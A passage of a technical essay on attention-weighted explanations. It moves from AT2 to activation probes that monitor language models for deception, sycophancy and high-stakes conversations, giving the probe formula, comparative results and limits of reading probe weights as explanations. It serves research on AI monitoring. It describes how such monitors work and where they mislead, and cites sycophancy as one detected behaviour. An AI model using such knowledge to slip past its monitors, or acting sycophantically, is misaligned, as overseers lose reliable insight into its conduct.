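AT2 shows that attention weights contain enough information for a good explanation, but the explanation is a learned score rather than a heatmap of the weights. The score is faithful because it was learned from trials in which tokens were hidden. The tests also hide tokens, so they favour AT2 over gradients, just as deletion tests favour LIME. AT2 gives each head a fixed coefficient, which can account for a head that usually adds little, but not for value vectors that differ from token to token or for a head whose behaviours matter to different degrees.

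### Attention probes

The design from 2019 has meanwhile returned in tools for monitoring language models. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags something about the text, such as deception. An attention probe averages the activations with learned weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, defines it as

f = Σₕ Σₜ αₕₜ (vₕ·yₜ), where αₕₜ = exp(qₕ·yₜ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)

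Here yₜ is the activation at token t after a small network has processed it, and qₕ and vₕ are learned vectors for each of the probe's heads. With one head, vₕ·yₜ is a token score and f is the weighted average of these scores, exactly like the logit of the standard classifier, but with the language model in place of the BiLSTM. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a sigmoid then turns f into a probability.

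The mixing of words therefore occurs again. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that each activation already contains context from the preceding tokens. The sigmoid also brings back saturation, and many different sets of weights can again give the same output.

The question of whether the model needs attention at all also carries over. EleutherAI's *attention probes* compares probes that use attention with probes that average all activations equally. Eight-head attention probes mostly did better on one collection of data sets, but single-head probes had mixed results. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations. On conversations unlike the training data, equal weights gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.774, compared with 0.755 for learned attention.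 *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found attention consistently worse than equal weights when one class was rare. Balancing the classes helped, probably because a probe trained on few examples of the important tokens learns little about where to attend.

By Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test, such results are a reason not to present a probe's weights as an explanation, though the weights can look convincing. EleutherAI calls them "sometimes illuminating" and gives the example of a probe that attends to gender-related words in biographies. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's examples, a probe for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim, puts 38% of its weight on the word that repeats the user's wrong answer. Nobody has shown that the probe's output depends on this weighting, although it is plausible because the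 sycophantic and honest replies differ mainly in that word. Bajwa and Poesio also average the scores of three probes trained from different seeds, so the final score comes from three sets of attention weights.

Probes are easier to explain than the 2019 classifiers in one respect. Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged, so it cannot cause the encoder to move evidence between positions, as training Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary could. As with the standard classifier, a developer can also display each position's contribution instead of the weights. For a probe, this contribution is αₕₜ(vₕ·yₜ) summed over the heads.

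Even this display explains only the probe. If a deception probe highlights a phrase, what the probe read at that phrase contributed to its warning, but the phrase may not have affected the language model's reply. To find out whether it did, a reviewer has to remove the phrase from the prompt and run the language model again.
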